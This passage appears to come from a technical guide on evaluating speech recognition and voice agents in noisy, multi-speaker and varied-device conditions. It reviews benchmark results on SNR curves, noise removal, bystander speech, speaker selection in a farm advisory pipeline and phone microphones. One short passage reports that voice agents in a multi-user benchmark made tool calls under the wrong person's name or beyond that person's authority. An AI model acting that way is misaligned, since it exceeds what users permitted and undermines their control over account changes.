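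The pump also keeps running when nobody is talking, and recognisers sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. The test set in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) includes 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds, 600 of music and 42 of near-silence. The correct output for all of them is an empty transcript. WER is undefined for these clips because the reference has no words, so the tester can instead count how many produce any text.

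### Choosing the bands

Researchers disagree widely about what counts as noisy. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) brought together 114 test scenarios for English and Spanish, including real environmental noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. It reported WER degradation, the WER under the test condition minus the WER on clean speech. The benchmark made results easier to compare, but its model rankings are now old and its noise stops at 10 dB. Chondhekar and colleagues call 10 dB severe, while *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025), which covers Hindi, Arabic, French and English, treats it as the mildest noise and goes down to −10 dB.

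The service's own calls are the best guide to which noise levels to test. A tester can measure the noise power during pauses, subtract it from the power while the caller speaks to estimate the speech power, and divide that estimate by the noise power to get the SNR. This fails if the phone system mutes the line between turns. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that 51% of the 10-millisecond frames in the call-centre recordings it examined were complete digital silence. The noise estimate from such pauses would be zero, so even a noisy call would look clean. Testers can instead record at the handset or use a model that estimates noise during speech.

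The tester then groups the calls by signal-to-noise ratio, for example above 20 dB, 10 to 20, 5 to 10, 0 to 5 and −5 to 0. Bands should be narrower where errors rise quickly. Each band needs enough calls and speakers for a reliable score, and a team with few recordings can fill the rare bands by mixing noise into cleaner calls.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and sorts existing recordings by estimated noise. On the noisiest 1–5% of recordings, its larger model still had an average character error rate of 10% or less, both for languages with plenty of training data and for those with under ten hours. Languages with little data were no more sensitive to noise. These results are encouraging, but the noise was only moderate, and the recordings came from speech collections rather than a phone service.

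### What a full curve shows

Pranida and colleagues tested much louder noise. They fine-tuned four versions of Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech in each of Javanese and Sundanese, then tested them on about ten hours from other speakers. They trained one set of models on clean speech and another on speech mixed with noise. The test noise came from eight categories not used in training. These are the WERs for the largest version.

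| SNR | Javanese, clean training | Javanese, noisy training | Sundanese, clean training | Sundanese, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 21.1% | 22.5% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 20 dB | 22.2% | 23.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 15 dB | 23.3% | 23.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 dB | 25.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 dB | 30.4% | 28.4% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 0 dB | 41.0% | 35.2% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| −5 dB | 62.9% | 48.4% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
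| −10 dB | 98.3% | 68.5% | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| −15 dB | 122.7% | 123.8% | 100.5% | 51.0% |
| −20 dB | 119.1% | 219.1% | 107.3% | 65.1% |

Errors barely change until the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 10 dB, and then they climb steeply. A test that stopped at 10 dB would make speech recognition in both languages look robust to noise.

The Javanese results also show why a single average can mislead. Noisy training lowers WER at every level from 10 dB down to −10 dB, but it raises the average over the four negative levels from 101% to 115%. The average is higher because of the −20 dB level, where both models' transcripts are useless and the noise-trained model's are longer.

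A curve of WER against SNR also helps each site choose between clean and noisy training. Suppose half the calls to a Sundanese service arrive at 20 dB and half at 0 dB. Noisy training gives an expected WER of 6.8%, compared with 8.4% for clean training. At a quieter site, with 95% of calls at 20 dB and the rest at 0 dB, clean training is slightly better, at 4.4% versus 4.6%.

An odd point on a curve can be a sign of a mistake in the test itself. After training on clean Javanese speech, the smaller Turbo version of the model had a WER of 24% without noise and 72% at 20 dB, which is very light noise. No other model showed a similar jump, so a fault in the run seems more likely than a real effect.

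For a low-resource language, the most important comparison may be with the original Whisper. Without fine-tuning, its largest version had a WER of 78.9% on clean Sundanese. The fine-tuned model did that badly only when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. A team using Whisper without fine-tuning would do better to collect Sundanese recordings before working on pump noise.

These figures come from sentences read aloud, and the test noises included squeaks, grunts and stomach rumbles. The shape of the curve is more likely than the exact error rates to hold on a farm.

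### Why tool calls seemed to survive

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added DEMAND noise at 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB to tool requests spoken by synthetic voices. The noise had only a modest effect, which the flat part of the curve helps explain.

That finding covers only Qwen3-Omni, one of seven models the study compared on speech. It also covers noise only down to 5 dB, and the curve for Javanese and Sundanese is steepest below that. *Audio2Tool* (2026), which also used synthetic speech, added crowd chatter, mechanical hum and sudden noises at 15, 5 and −5 dB, and performance dropped significantly. According to the survey *Voice Agents* (2026), task completion on the tau-Voice benchmark, which tests whole conversations, was 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions.

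A quality check by Laskar and colleagues, who also ran their audio through Whisper, gives another reason for caution. For one of the three voice generators, WER was 4.75% on clean audio, 7.33% at 20 dB and 7.15% at 5 dB. The other two generators show the same pattern, a jump from clean to noisy and then almost no change. Normally, WER at 20 dB should be close to that on clean audio, and WER at 5 dB should be noticeably worse. The noisy clips may have differed from the clean ones in some other way, or the mixing may have missed its target noise levels. Anyone running a noise test can easily do this check, and should find out why if errors don't rise with the noise.

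The study is more informative about other causes of failure. Making the written requests vaguer cut Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 62.2% to 37.6%, while switching from clear text to clean speech lowered it by only 1.8 points. When a model succeeded with text but failed with speech, the most common error was a wrong value in an otherwise correct tool call, which accounted for 39.5% to 57.2% of these failures in the three models analysed. The farmer's "fifty" is this kind of error, and it can happen even without pump noise.

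### How people speak in real noise

Whatever noise is mixed into a recording, the speaker didn't hear it and so didn't adjust to it. In noisy places, people involuntarily raise their voices and change their articulation, which is known as the Lombard effect. *ProLombard* (2026) describes these changes as making speech easier to understand in noise, so a test that uses mixed recordings might be too hard.

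*Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) supports this with synthetic speech. The experiment held SNR fixed, so the louder voice had no advantage from volume. Clearer articulation still lowered WER in restaurant chatter, overlapping speech and white noise.

For CHiME-3, a speech recognition challenge that Vincent and colleagues analysed, twelve Americans read newspaper sentences into a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. The organisers then recorded the same sentences in a soundproof booth and mixed in the noise from the original recordings at the same SNR.

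| Speakers | WER in real noise | WER with mixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 18.70% | 18.71% |
| Test set | 33.23% | 21.59% |

Mixing noise into booth recordings predicted the error rate almost perfectly for the development speakers but predicted far too few errors for the test speakers. According to Vincent and colleagues, the main reason is that the test speakers were less intelligible in real noise than in the booth, while the development speakers were equally intelligible in both. With 12 speakers split between training, development and test, a few individuals could easily produce this difference. The recognisers are also old, but using a newer one would not remove the change in the speakers' voices.

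The lack of a listener may explain part of the disagreement. In *Robust speech recognition analysis and equalization of Lombard effect in Czech corpora*, Boril criticises most earlier studies for having people read in noise without feedback on whether they were intelligible. Someone trying to make a neighbour understand a dose has more reason to speak clearly than someone reading a newspaper sentence to a tablet.

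A tester can make recordings more like a real call by playing pump noise through a farmer's headphones while she gives an instruction to a listener who has to write it down. The microphone then captures how she speaks in noise without recording the noise itself, and the tester can add the pump noise afterwards at each level. Noise levels measured relative to speech in real calls already reflect how loudly people speak there. But if the tester combines levels from a sound meter in the field with speech recorded in a quiet room, the mix will be too harsh, because people speak louder in noise.

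### From the studio to the field

Even with the right voice and the right pump noise, a person reading a script doesn't sound much like a caller working out what to say. *Vividh-ASR*, from Adalat AI, a company that makes speech recognition for Indian courts, measures this difference in Hindi and Malayalam, using recordings divided into four groups. These are the Malayalam results for IndicWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned for Indian languages.

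| Recordings | WER |
|---|---|
| Studio, read aloud | 38.07% |
| Broadcast | 32.43% |
| Spontaneous and crowdsourced | 65.74% |
| Read aloud, with synthetic noise | 46.92% |

The noisy group is about 9 points worse than the studio group, and the spontaneous group is almost 28 points worse. The groups aren't matched, since they contain different sentences and speakers, and the spontaneous recordings may also be noisy. Still, a team that only added noise to studio speech would miss most of the gap between studio and spontaneous speech. Adalat AI acknowledges that synthetic noise can't replace tests on real recordings.

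Fine-tuning IndicWhisper on spontaneous speech reduced its WER on that group to 41.57%, but raised it to 51.36% on the noisy group and 43.12% on broadcasts. The overall average improved, so a team looking only at that number would have missed these two increases.

A similar gap appears in West Africa. According to *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026), a Fongbe recogniser had a WER of 9.48% on carefully collected speech, but human raters gave its transcripts of YouTube audio only 36.5 out of 100. Hausa transcripts scored 57.4. The ratings cover only 50 samples per language. The videos also contain music, unfamiliar topics and switches into French or English, so noise is only one possible cause of the gap.

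Mixed recordings are therefore best for measuring how a particular noise affects recognition, and field recordings are best for estimating how often the service will fail. A team needs some of both. Even a few dozen real calls from beside a pump can show whether the results from mixed recordings are badly wrong.

### Removing noise before recognition

With current recognisers, cleaning up the audio before recognition often makes the results worse, even when the curve shows that noise is the problem.

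Chondhekar and colleagues took 500 mock medical consultations, mostly in English, and created nine noisy versions of each. They ran four recognisers on all ten versions, with and without first applying MetricGAN+, a widely used noise remover. Noise removal increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and version. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.82% to 25.83%. Even on the original recordings, it added 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

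At 10 dB, even perfect noise removal could have lowered Whisper's error rate by only about two points, because the rate was still 6.54% with the same noise at 50 dB. But the loudest white noise raised the error rate by nearly 10 points, and the remover added another 35. The result is strong evidence against this remover, but weaker evidence against newer ones or against removing real noise at 0 dB, which the study didn't test.

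*Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) gives two common explanations for why removing noise can make recognition worse. The noise remover can introduce artificial sounds, and it can delete quiet speech sounds that the recogniser needs, such as the final "n" in "fifteen". One simple remedy is to blend some of the original noisy audio back in.

Better-sounding audio does not guarantee better recognition. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), three noise removers all raised four automatic sound-quality scores for speech recorded inside a scanner, but their effect on recognition depended on the remover and the recogniser. A team that picks a noise remover by listening to samples could easily choose one that makes the recogniser miss doses.

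Noise removal has worked better on devices with several microphones. On the real CHiME-3 test recordings, one method that combined the tablet's microphones cut WER from 33.23% to 14.65%, with a recogniser retrained on the processed audio. Such gains need checking in real noise. Vincent and colleagues report that another method cut WER from 18.71% to 10.78% on simulated development recordings, but only from 18.70% to 18.20% on real ones, because the simulation had left out sound reflections. A phone service usually receives a single channel, so any multi-microphone processing has to happen on the handset.

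Ordinary noise removal doesn't help much when the unwanted sound is another person talking, because it keeps all speech. A voice isolator tries to keep only the caller's voice. Averaged over Zolkepli's nine test sets, the error rate was 46.76% with no processing, 38.81% with a noise remover and 14.77% with his isolator. But on clean calls with a single speaker, where any change to the audio is damage, the isolator's error rate was 5.58% and the noise remover's was 2.07%. An isolator could do more harm than good for a service whose callers are mostly alone.

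The phone may already suppress noise before the service receives the call, so a second noise remover on the server could delete more of the speech. A team can test this by running the same clean and noisy calls with the server's remover on and off, then comparing the results in each signal-to-noise band. If removal helps only below 5 dB, the service can switch it on only for those calls.

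## Televisions, bystanders and helpers in the recording

Pump noise makes the farmer's words harder to hear, while a television in the same room adds other words, so a service can recognize every word correctly and still act on the wrong person's speech. If the farmer says "fifteen" and a bystander says "fifty", the service may treat the second number as a correction. Ivry and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which voice assistants made this mistake.

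### How a second voice causes errors

*VoxLock* (Siddiqui, 2026) measured how much of the word error rate (WER) comes from other people's speech, using 265 real recordings of a main talker with a second voice in the room. Krisp, a company that sells voice filters, published the recordings. Without any filtering, the recogniser had a WER of 23.21%, but it lost or misheard only 4.28% of the main talker's words. The other 19 percentage points came from inserted words, almost all spoken by someone else.

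A noise remover reduced WER to 13.30% but still let through about 23 background words a minute. VoxLock, which uses a three-second sample of the caller's voice to filter out everyone else, reduced WER to 4.95%. It let through nine background words in 85 minutes, compared with 5,674 in the unfiltered audio. The share of the main talker's words that were lost barely changed, at 4.22%, so the recogniser had picked up that person's speech about as well without the filter.

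A second voice can also make the agent stop talking. Voice agents usually pause when the caller interrupts, but ordinary voice activity detection responds to anyone's speech. Zolkepli counted these false interruptions in simulated phone conversations with babble, street and household sounds, music or another voice in the background. With no filter, there were 2.77 per minute of agent speech. One noise remover raised the rate to 5.33, because the detector more readily classifies a voice as speech once the noise is gone. Filters that isolate the caller lowered the rate to around one, and all of these filters had the most difficulty with another voice in the background.

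The greeting is prone to false interruptions because the caller hasn't spoken yet, so the filter may lock onto the television. Greetings made up 11% of the agents' speaking time but 48–78% of the false interruptions when isolators were used. To prevent this, Zolkepli blocks all voices until the filter has identified the caller. This cut false interruptions from 1.02 to 0.78 a minute, but callers who spoke within the first second lost a quarter of the louder parts of their first turn.

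A voice isolator cannot solve the problem when the unwanted speech comes from the user. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) describes a speech-to-speech model that stopped in the middle of an explanation because the user had asked a roommate about food, and then tried to answer the question. The model would have needed to detect whom the user was talking to.

### Fourteen agents with a television on

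In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested how much background speech affects whole calls. Their benchmark, VAmoS Energy, has 100 tasks for an electricity company's billing line. A voice model simulates the caller and makes two to four requests, such as recording a payment and switching to paperless bills. To complete a call, the agent must respect the identity check, make exactly the right account changes and meet the task's other requirements.

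They ran 14 systems three times on each task, for 4,200 calls. They then excluded 402 calls: 305 in which the simulated caller departed from its instructions, 60 with incorrect verdicts and 37 lost by the platform. Only 36 of the excluded calls had passed, so the exclusions raised overall completion from 27.2% to 29.1%. The top five systems stayed in the same order.

| Background | Completion, all systems pooled |
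|---|---|
| Clean | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with the television on. Call records show that agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's speech and answered it or cancelled their own replies.

The television was probably too quiet to drown out the caller. Meyer and colleagues set every background to 0.3% of a fixed reference speech energy, or about 25 dB below it. Ordinary noise at that level has little effect on recognition, as the Javanese and Sundanese results showed, and street noise didn't lower completion here either.

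However, the signal-to-noise ratio at any given moment can differ from the 25 dB figure, because the reference level stayed the same however loudly the simulated caller spoke, and the television recording, a technology news programme, has periodic gaps. If the average level included those gaps, the presenters were louder than the setting implies when they spoke.

Each task had different backgrounds across its three runs, so the conditions also differ in their mix of tasks. With roughly 950 calls per condition, the small advantage for street noise could easily be chance, but the 30-point drop with television is far too large to be explained by chance.

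Configuration may explain part of the drop. Meyer and colleagues built their own connections to the agents and tested one setup per vendor. They connected OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and turned off denoising in another platform, Vapi. Vendors might do better with their own settings, particularly if they isolate the caller's voice, so the 8.6% is best read as an example of what can happen without that protection.

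Even in good conditions, these were hard calls. The best system, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% across all backgrounds.

| Type of system | Number tested | Completion, all backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-speech | 6 | 25.6–44.7% |
| Bundled voice platform | 3 | 19.8–36.4% |
| Cascade assembled from separate parts | 5 | 17.3–29.4% |

The table doesn't show that speech-to-speech designs are inherently better. Six of the other eight systems used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the other components matter a lot too.

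Completion fell from 56.3% with two requests to 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four, though the tasks also differed. Of the calls that the simulated caller rated as successful, 54.2% had failed.

### Adding a second voice to a test

A tester can mix in a second voice much as they would pump noise, but the voice has to sound as if it comes from elsewhere in the room. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) lowered a different speaker's voice by 15 dB, removed frequencies above 3 kHz and added an echo delayed by a tenth of a second. To simulate a user turning away to talk to someone else, they made the user's own voice 8 dB quieter, weakened its high frequencies and added two reflections. They played these clips while the model was talking and recorded whether it answered the overlapping speech, continued its reply or expressed confusion.

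The study also tested genuine interruptions as a control. Amazon's Nova Sonic responded to background speech in only 1% of trials, but it carried on with its previous answer in 71% of genuine interruptions. GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of genuine interruptions and 93% of background speech. Both models are now old, but the trade-off still matters, because an agent that ignores everyone would get a perfect score on a test containing only background speech.

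Newer models still sometimes reply when no one has addressed them. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations cut off before anyone had addressed the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied in 21.5% of the English cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. In another test, a bystander spoke while the model was answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered correctly in 86.5% of cases, compared with 43.6% for the open model Qwen3-Omni. Models that can't listen while talking received the bystander's words as a new turn, so this test only approximates a live interruption.

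Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, define ignoring irrelevant speech as staying silent while it happens and then leaving its content out of the reply. An agent could stay silent while a neighbour says "fifty" and still save that as the dose, so a tester also has to check what the service stored.

For the spray request, a tester could record three variants: a television in the local language, a neighbour calling out "fifty" just after the farmer says "fifteen", and the farmer turning away to ask her son for the bottle. Each variant needs a matching clean run. The second voice should come in at different points across runs, including during the greeting and while the agent reads back the dose. Short asides are also worth including, such as the "hold on" and "one sec" that callers say to someone else in the realistic condition of *τ-Voice* (2026).

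### FarmerChat, step by step

A live filter has to choose a voice within seconds, but software that processes a recorded question can examine the whole clip first. Digital Green's pipeline for FarmerChat (also written Farmer.Chat) does this. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* that about one clip in five has more than one speaker, often because an extension worker or relative is helping the farmer use the app and talking at the same time.

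The pipeline works as follows:

1. **Measure.** The software calculates the clip's loudness, silence, amount of speech and estimated noise.
2. **Clean if needed.** A noise remover runs on noisy clips, with its effect capped at 6 dB to protect the speech.
3. **Separate the speakers.** Diarization works out who spoke when.
4. **Keep the farmer.** The software ignores anyone who spoke for less than a second or for less than a quarter as long as the longest speaker. It keeps the loudest of the rest, with a little padding around each turn.
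5. **Transcribe.** An unmodified recogniser transcribes the remaining audio.
6. **Repair terms.** Fixed rules correct garbled farm words using a list of about 18,000 terms.

Singh and colleagues plan to add a final stage that flags doubtful transcripts, but they have not tested it. Their experiments used the dataset's existing noise labels to choose which clips to clean, so the results don't test the automatic measurements in step 1.

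They ran the pipeline on 2,673 clips in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, 522 of them with several speakers. The table gives WER as each stage is added. The first three recognisers run in the cloud, and IndicConformer runs on the device.

| Clips | Recogniser | Raw audio | + cleaning | + speaker selection | + repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 43.6% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| All | Sarvam | 39.9% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
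| All | Azure | 43.9% | 44.3% | 37.0% | 36.9% |
| All | IndicConformer | 36.5% | 36.5% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Multi-speaker | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82.5% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| Multi-speaker | Sarvam | 71.3% | 71.9% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Multi-speaker | Azure | 68.6% | 69.7% | 46.6% | 46.5% |
| Multi-speaker | IndicConformer | 50.8% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from speaker selection. On multi-speaker clips, it cut error by 23 to 31 points for the cloud recognisers and by 7.5 for IndicConformer, which had probably been transcribing fewer of the bystanders' words. Across all clips, IndicConformer was the best of the four recognisers on raw audio, but Sarvam and Gemini overtook it once the other speakers were removed. A team that chooses a recogniser before adding speaker selection could therefore end up with a less accurate one.

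Cleaning had a small overall effect, but results differed widely between recognisers. On the 94 noisiest clips, it lowered Gemini's WER by 14.7 points but raised Sarvam's by 6.1 and Azure's by 3.4. Gemini did better on only 28 of those clips and worse on 20, so its gain came from a few large improvements. In a small pilot, a blind judge did not prefer answers based on cleaner transcripts of noisy clips.

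None of the nine existing diarization systems, which separate a recording by speaker, worked well on these recordings, mostly because they mistook background noise for speech. Fine-tuning one of them on field audio cut its diarization error rate, which combines missed speech, false speech and confusion between speakers, from 41.7% to 21.4%. But a lower diarization error rate doesn't guarantee a better transcript. Azure's diarizer had a clearly higher diarization error rate, yet its segments led to almost the same word error rate after the software matched up the speakers (43.1% against 43.5%). Testers should therefore compare diarizers by the resulting transcripts.

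Diarizers also differ in how many speakers they detect. In Digital Green's earlier benchmark, M S and colleagues list the share of Hindi recordings with several speakers as 56.6% for Google's Chirp 3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1% for Azure. Keeping only the main speaker cut Gemini's WER from 53.5% to 18.5% and Azure's from 31.0% to 25.6%. M S and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how many recordings have several speakers. But the shares appear to be each system's own count, so the benefit may depend just as much on how readily a system picks up other voices.

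The loudest-speaker rule relies on the farmer holding the phone. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a helper holds it and asks the farmer what he wants to know, and the farmer asks about pests in his mustard. The helper speaks for 2.6 seconds in total and the farmer for 2.0, so both are eligible. If the helper was louder, the rule would choose him.

Simpler rules have similar trouble. Choosing the person with the longest single turn found the right speaker in 77.0% of multi-speaker clips. Choosing whoever spoke first was right in only 42.8%, barely better than picking at random. The second result matters for live filters because they learn the caller's voice from the start of the call. Siddiqui warns that VoxLock keeps the wrong person if a bystander dominates the first few seconds. In a test that deliberately gave VoxLock a sample of someone else's voice, the share of the caller's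 words lost or misheard rose from about 8% to 17%.

Speaker selection can also cut off the farmer's first and last words. In a pilot with 90 single-speaker clips, it reduced WER from 45.5% to 37.4%, but a score combining how many of the farmer's words survived with how much of the transcript was the farmer's fell from 71.2% to 66.7%. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend selecting a speaker only when a diarizer detects a second person talking for at least a second. This check matched the human speaker count on 76% of 149 pilot clips.

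The last step, repair, changes a word only if farmers almost never use it and there is one clear replacement. It can turn the non-word "kharpatva" back into "kharpatvar" (weed), but it won't correct "daava" (claim) to "dava" (medicine), because both are real words. It would likewise leave a wrong "fifty" unchanged. Across the four recognisers, repair changed 194 transcripts. WER fell in 37 of them, rose in 17 and stayed the same in 140. Repair also recovered slightly more farm terms with every recogniser.

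### References that reward transcribing a bystander

If the reference transcript combines several speakers, a system that correctly transcribes only the intended speaker can get a worse word error rate than one that transcribes everyone. Singh and colleagues audited 825 annotated clips, including 157 with more than one speaker. In 47 of those, the single-line reference included someone else's words as well as the farmer's.

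In the mustard clip, for example, the helper's question ("brother, which question are you going to ask") and the farmer's ("mustard is getting pests, tell me about that") are both eight words long in English translation.

| Transcript | WER, reference with both speakers | WER, reference with farmer only |
|---|---|---|
| Both speakers | 0% | 100% |
| Farmer only | 50% | 0% |

With the combined reference, a pipeline that correctly removes the helper gets a 50% error rate, and one that passes both questions to the advice model gets a perfect score. A team using these references could conclude that speaker selection makes the service worse.

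Under Digital Green's newer annotation rules, annotators transcribe each speaker separately with timestamps and label the person asking the farming question, and scoring uses only that person's turns. The timestamps also make diarization errors measurable. Annotators write what the farmer actually said and put the standard spelling in braces, because people tend to write the word they know the speaker meant. The audit found such spellings in 183 clips.

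### When more than one speaker is a user

Sometimes the service needs the second person's speech. If the farmer's husband knows the right dose and corrects her, a filter that keeps only her voice removes his correction. The test therefore has to specify who may give instructions and what each person may change.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 voice agents on 800 cases in which several simulated users shared a conversation, each with their own goals and permissions. An agent succeeded only if it met every user's requirements and kept private information private. The best success rate was 62.24% on tasks without tools and 65.44% on tasks with them. Every open-weight model (one whose weights are public) stayed below 20%. For the four agents tested with tools, success rates were 20–29% lower, in relative terms, with groups of four to seven people than with groups of two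 or three.

Overlapping speech causes part of the difficulty. Presenting the same speech one turn at a time raised the best open-weight model's success rate from 19.4% to 26.8%. Labelling who was speaking and summarising each request brought it only to 31.4%, so the model still often failed to reconcile what different people wanted.

Agents also reached some correct results through improper tool calls. Depending on the agent, 22–72% of sessions with tools included at least one call made under the wrong person's name or beyond what that person could authorise. Counting those sessions as failures lowered success rates by 11 to 24 points.

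## Microphones, phones and distance

Which phone the farmer uses, and how she holds it, affect recognition even when nobody else is in the room.

### What a handset does to speech

Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, and this pattern is its frequency response. A weak response at high frequencies dulls the sounds that distinguish many consonants. The electronics also add a faint hiss, or self-noise, which matters most when the speech is quiet. If someone shouts close to the phone, the signal can exceed the largest value the phone can store, so the phone clips the waveform, or cuts off its peaks. Turning the volume down afterwards doesn't restore them. A hand, a pocket or years of dust over the microphone can also muffle the voice.

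The phone's software then alters the sound. Automatic gain control turns quiet sound up and loud sound down, so it may turn the pump up whenever the farmer pauses. Noise suppression can delete soft speech. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half the sampling rate, which is how many times a second the phone measures the sound. At 8,000 samples a second, the recording loses everything above 4 kHz.

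In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same audio to 20 smartphones released between 2018 and 2022 in a room without echoes. They used an app that was supposed to save the sound unprocessed, but the recordings still differed. The Huawei P30 and ROG Phone 5 boosted the frequencies typical of speech. The Xiaomi 12 and 12 Pro saved files at 44,100 samples a second that contained nothing above 8 kHz. The Moto G9 Power appeared to write pure silence whenever it detected no speech. Other Xiaomi and Motorola phones did neither, so one phone can't represent a whole brand.

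The cut at 8 kHz probably does little harm, because many recognisers work at 16,000 samples a second. Muting is riskier, because if the phone mistakes the quiet end of "fifteen" for silence, the service never receives it. Built-in noise suppression may also raise errors. The noise remover that Chondhekar and colleagues tested did so, but phone makers use other methods, which may do better or worse.

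### Moving the phone away

In open air, speech gets about 6 dB quieter each time the distance from the mouth doubles. Moving the phone from 5 cm to 40 cm doubles the distance three times, so the speech reaching it gets about 18 dB quieter. The pump stays as loud, so a call at 20 dB SNR drops to about 2 dB, where errors in Javanese and Sundanese were already rising steeply. Indoors, the walls also reflect the voice. Close to the mouth, the direct sound masks these reflections, but farther away they smear each speech sound into the next.

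For *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025), 98 actors recorded English phrases at home on smartphones in 19 positions. These are the results for Whisper's turbo version.

| Where the phone was | WER |
|---|---|
| Near the body | 22.4% |
| 1–2 metres away | 26.8% |
| Across the room | 32.1% |
| Outside the room | 45.3% |

The rates are high partly because the phrases were nonsense ("ripped ocean jumper") and the actors shouted some of them. Shouting raised WER from 23.3% to 37.4%, so a farmer's shouting at a distant phone may not help. The effect of distance is probably larger than this table shows, because Tuttösí and colleagues discarded recordings in which the phone was too far away to capture any discernible speech. They also put phones in pockets, in bags and under hands, but grouped these with the uncovered phones at the same distance. The effect of covering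 the microphone is therefore still unknown, although anyone could measure it from the public recordings.

### Recording one speaker on several devices

The most natural way to compare phones is to place several near a person and record her giving the instruction once. Every phone then captures the same voice, words and background noise. But only one phone can be at her mouth, so the tester should swap the phones' positions from one speaker to the next. Adding a phone later means bringing people back to record again.

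For *AISHELL-1*, Bu, Du and colleagues (2017) recorded Mandarin speakers with a studio microphone, Android phones and iPhones. They trained their recognisers on the studio recordings and tested them on recordings from all three types of device. The table gives character error rates for the weakest and strongest recognisers.

| Recogniser | Studio microphone | iPhones | Android phones |
|---|---|---|---|
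| Weakest | 12.23% | 12.64% | 11.88% |
| Strongest | 7.62% | 10.90% | 10.09% |

The better recogniser's error rate was 4.6 points lower on studio audio but only about 1.8 points lower on phones, so a studio test alone would have overstated the improvement for callers. The gap between iPhones and Android phones was small, but each group combined several models, so one bad phone model could have gone unnoticed.

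Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a newer comparison of this kind in *MUSCAT*, though without phones. They recorded six conversations about scientific papers, in which one person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. A conference camera and a USB microphone array sat between the speakers, and one speaker wore smart glasses. The recordings were cut into segments, either by hand or by software, and then transcribed with Whisper.

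| How the audio was cut | Glasses | Conference camera | USB array |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12.1% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| By software that tracks speakers | 23.2% | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| By software that looks for pauses | 27.5% | 31.2% | 28.2% |

With hand-cut audio, the array's WER was almost six points higher than the camera's, even though the two were in similar positions. When speaker-tracking software cut the audio, the array had the lowest WER. Bad cuts that mixed two languages in one segment caused more errors than the choice of device did. Testers should therefore compare phones using the same automatic segmentation as the live service.

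Wearing the microphone usually helped. For the one English speaker who wore the glasses, WER was 15.1% with the glasses, 21.2% with the camera and 39.1% with the array. For the Vietnamese wearer, though, the glasses were the worst of the three. The whole collection is only about 65 minutes long, so individual voices strongly affect these figures.

### Replaying recordings to a rack of phones

Instead of asking a person to speak, a tester can play existing recordings through a loudspeaker to a rack of phones, all at the same distance, and repeat the session when a new phone comes out. This suits languages with few speakers available to record. The loudspeaker should have a flat frequency response, and the volume should match ordinary speech. This method doesn't capture the effects of how a caller grips the phone or moves while talking.

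In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) replayed 5.4 hours of English speech to three microphones for small computers. Mozilla's DeepSpeech2 recogniser had a WER of 6.5% on the original files.

| Microphone | Price | WER |
|---|---|---|
| ReSpeaker array | $80 | 23.5% |
| Plug-in USB microphone | $5 | 26.1% |
| Matrix Voice array | $55 | 41.1% |

The $5 microphone easily beat the $55 one, so price is a poor guide to accuracy. The microphones may not account for the whole rise in error rate from 6.5%, since the speech had also passed through a loudspeaker. Putting a high-quality reference microphone in the rack would show how much of the rise came from the replay. The recogniser is also old, and one trained on more varied recordings would probably lose less accuracy.

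Mathur and colleagues then trained software to make audio from one microphone resemble audio from another. With 15 minutes of unlabelled speech from each microphone, the software recovered about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the accuracy lost in recognising keywords and emotions. They didn't test whether it helps with full transcription.

### Simulating the device

Simulation needs even less equipment. The tester plays a tone that sweeps from low to high frequencies, records it on the phone and calculates the phone's impulse response, which describes how it would record a single sharp click. Convolving a clean recording with this response treats each sample of the recording as a small click and adds up the results:

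output[n] = Σ h[k] × input[n − k]

Here h is the impulse response, n is the sample being calculated and k counts back through earlier samples. One short measurement can then be used to make any recording, in any language, sound roughly as if it came from that phone. Room echo can be simulated the same way, using a response measured or calculated for the room. A realistic order is to add the echo and background noise first, then apply the phone's response, and then apply clipping, noise suppression and the codec.

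The formula treats loud and quiet sounds alike, so it can't reproduce automatic gain, muting or clipping. Salvi and colleagues compared simulated recordings with real ones by training software to identify which phone made a recording. Its accuracy on real recordings was an average of 9% lower when they trained it on simulated ones.

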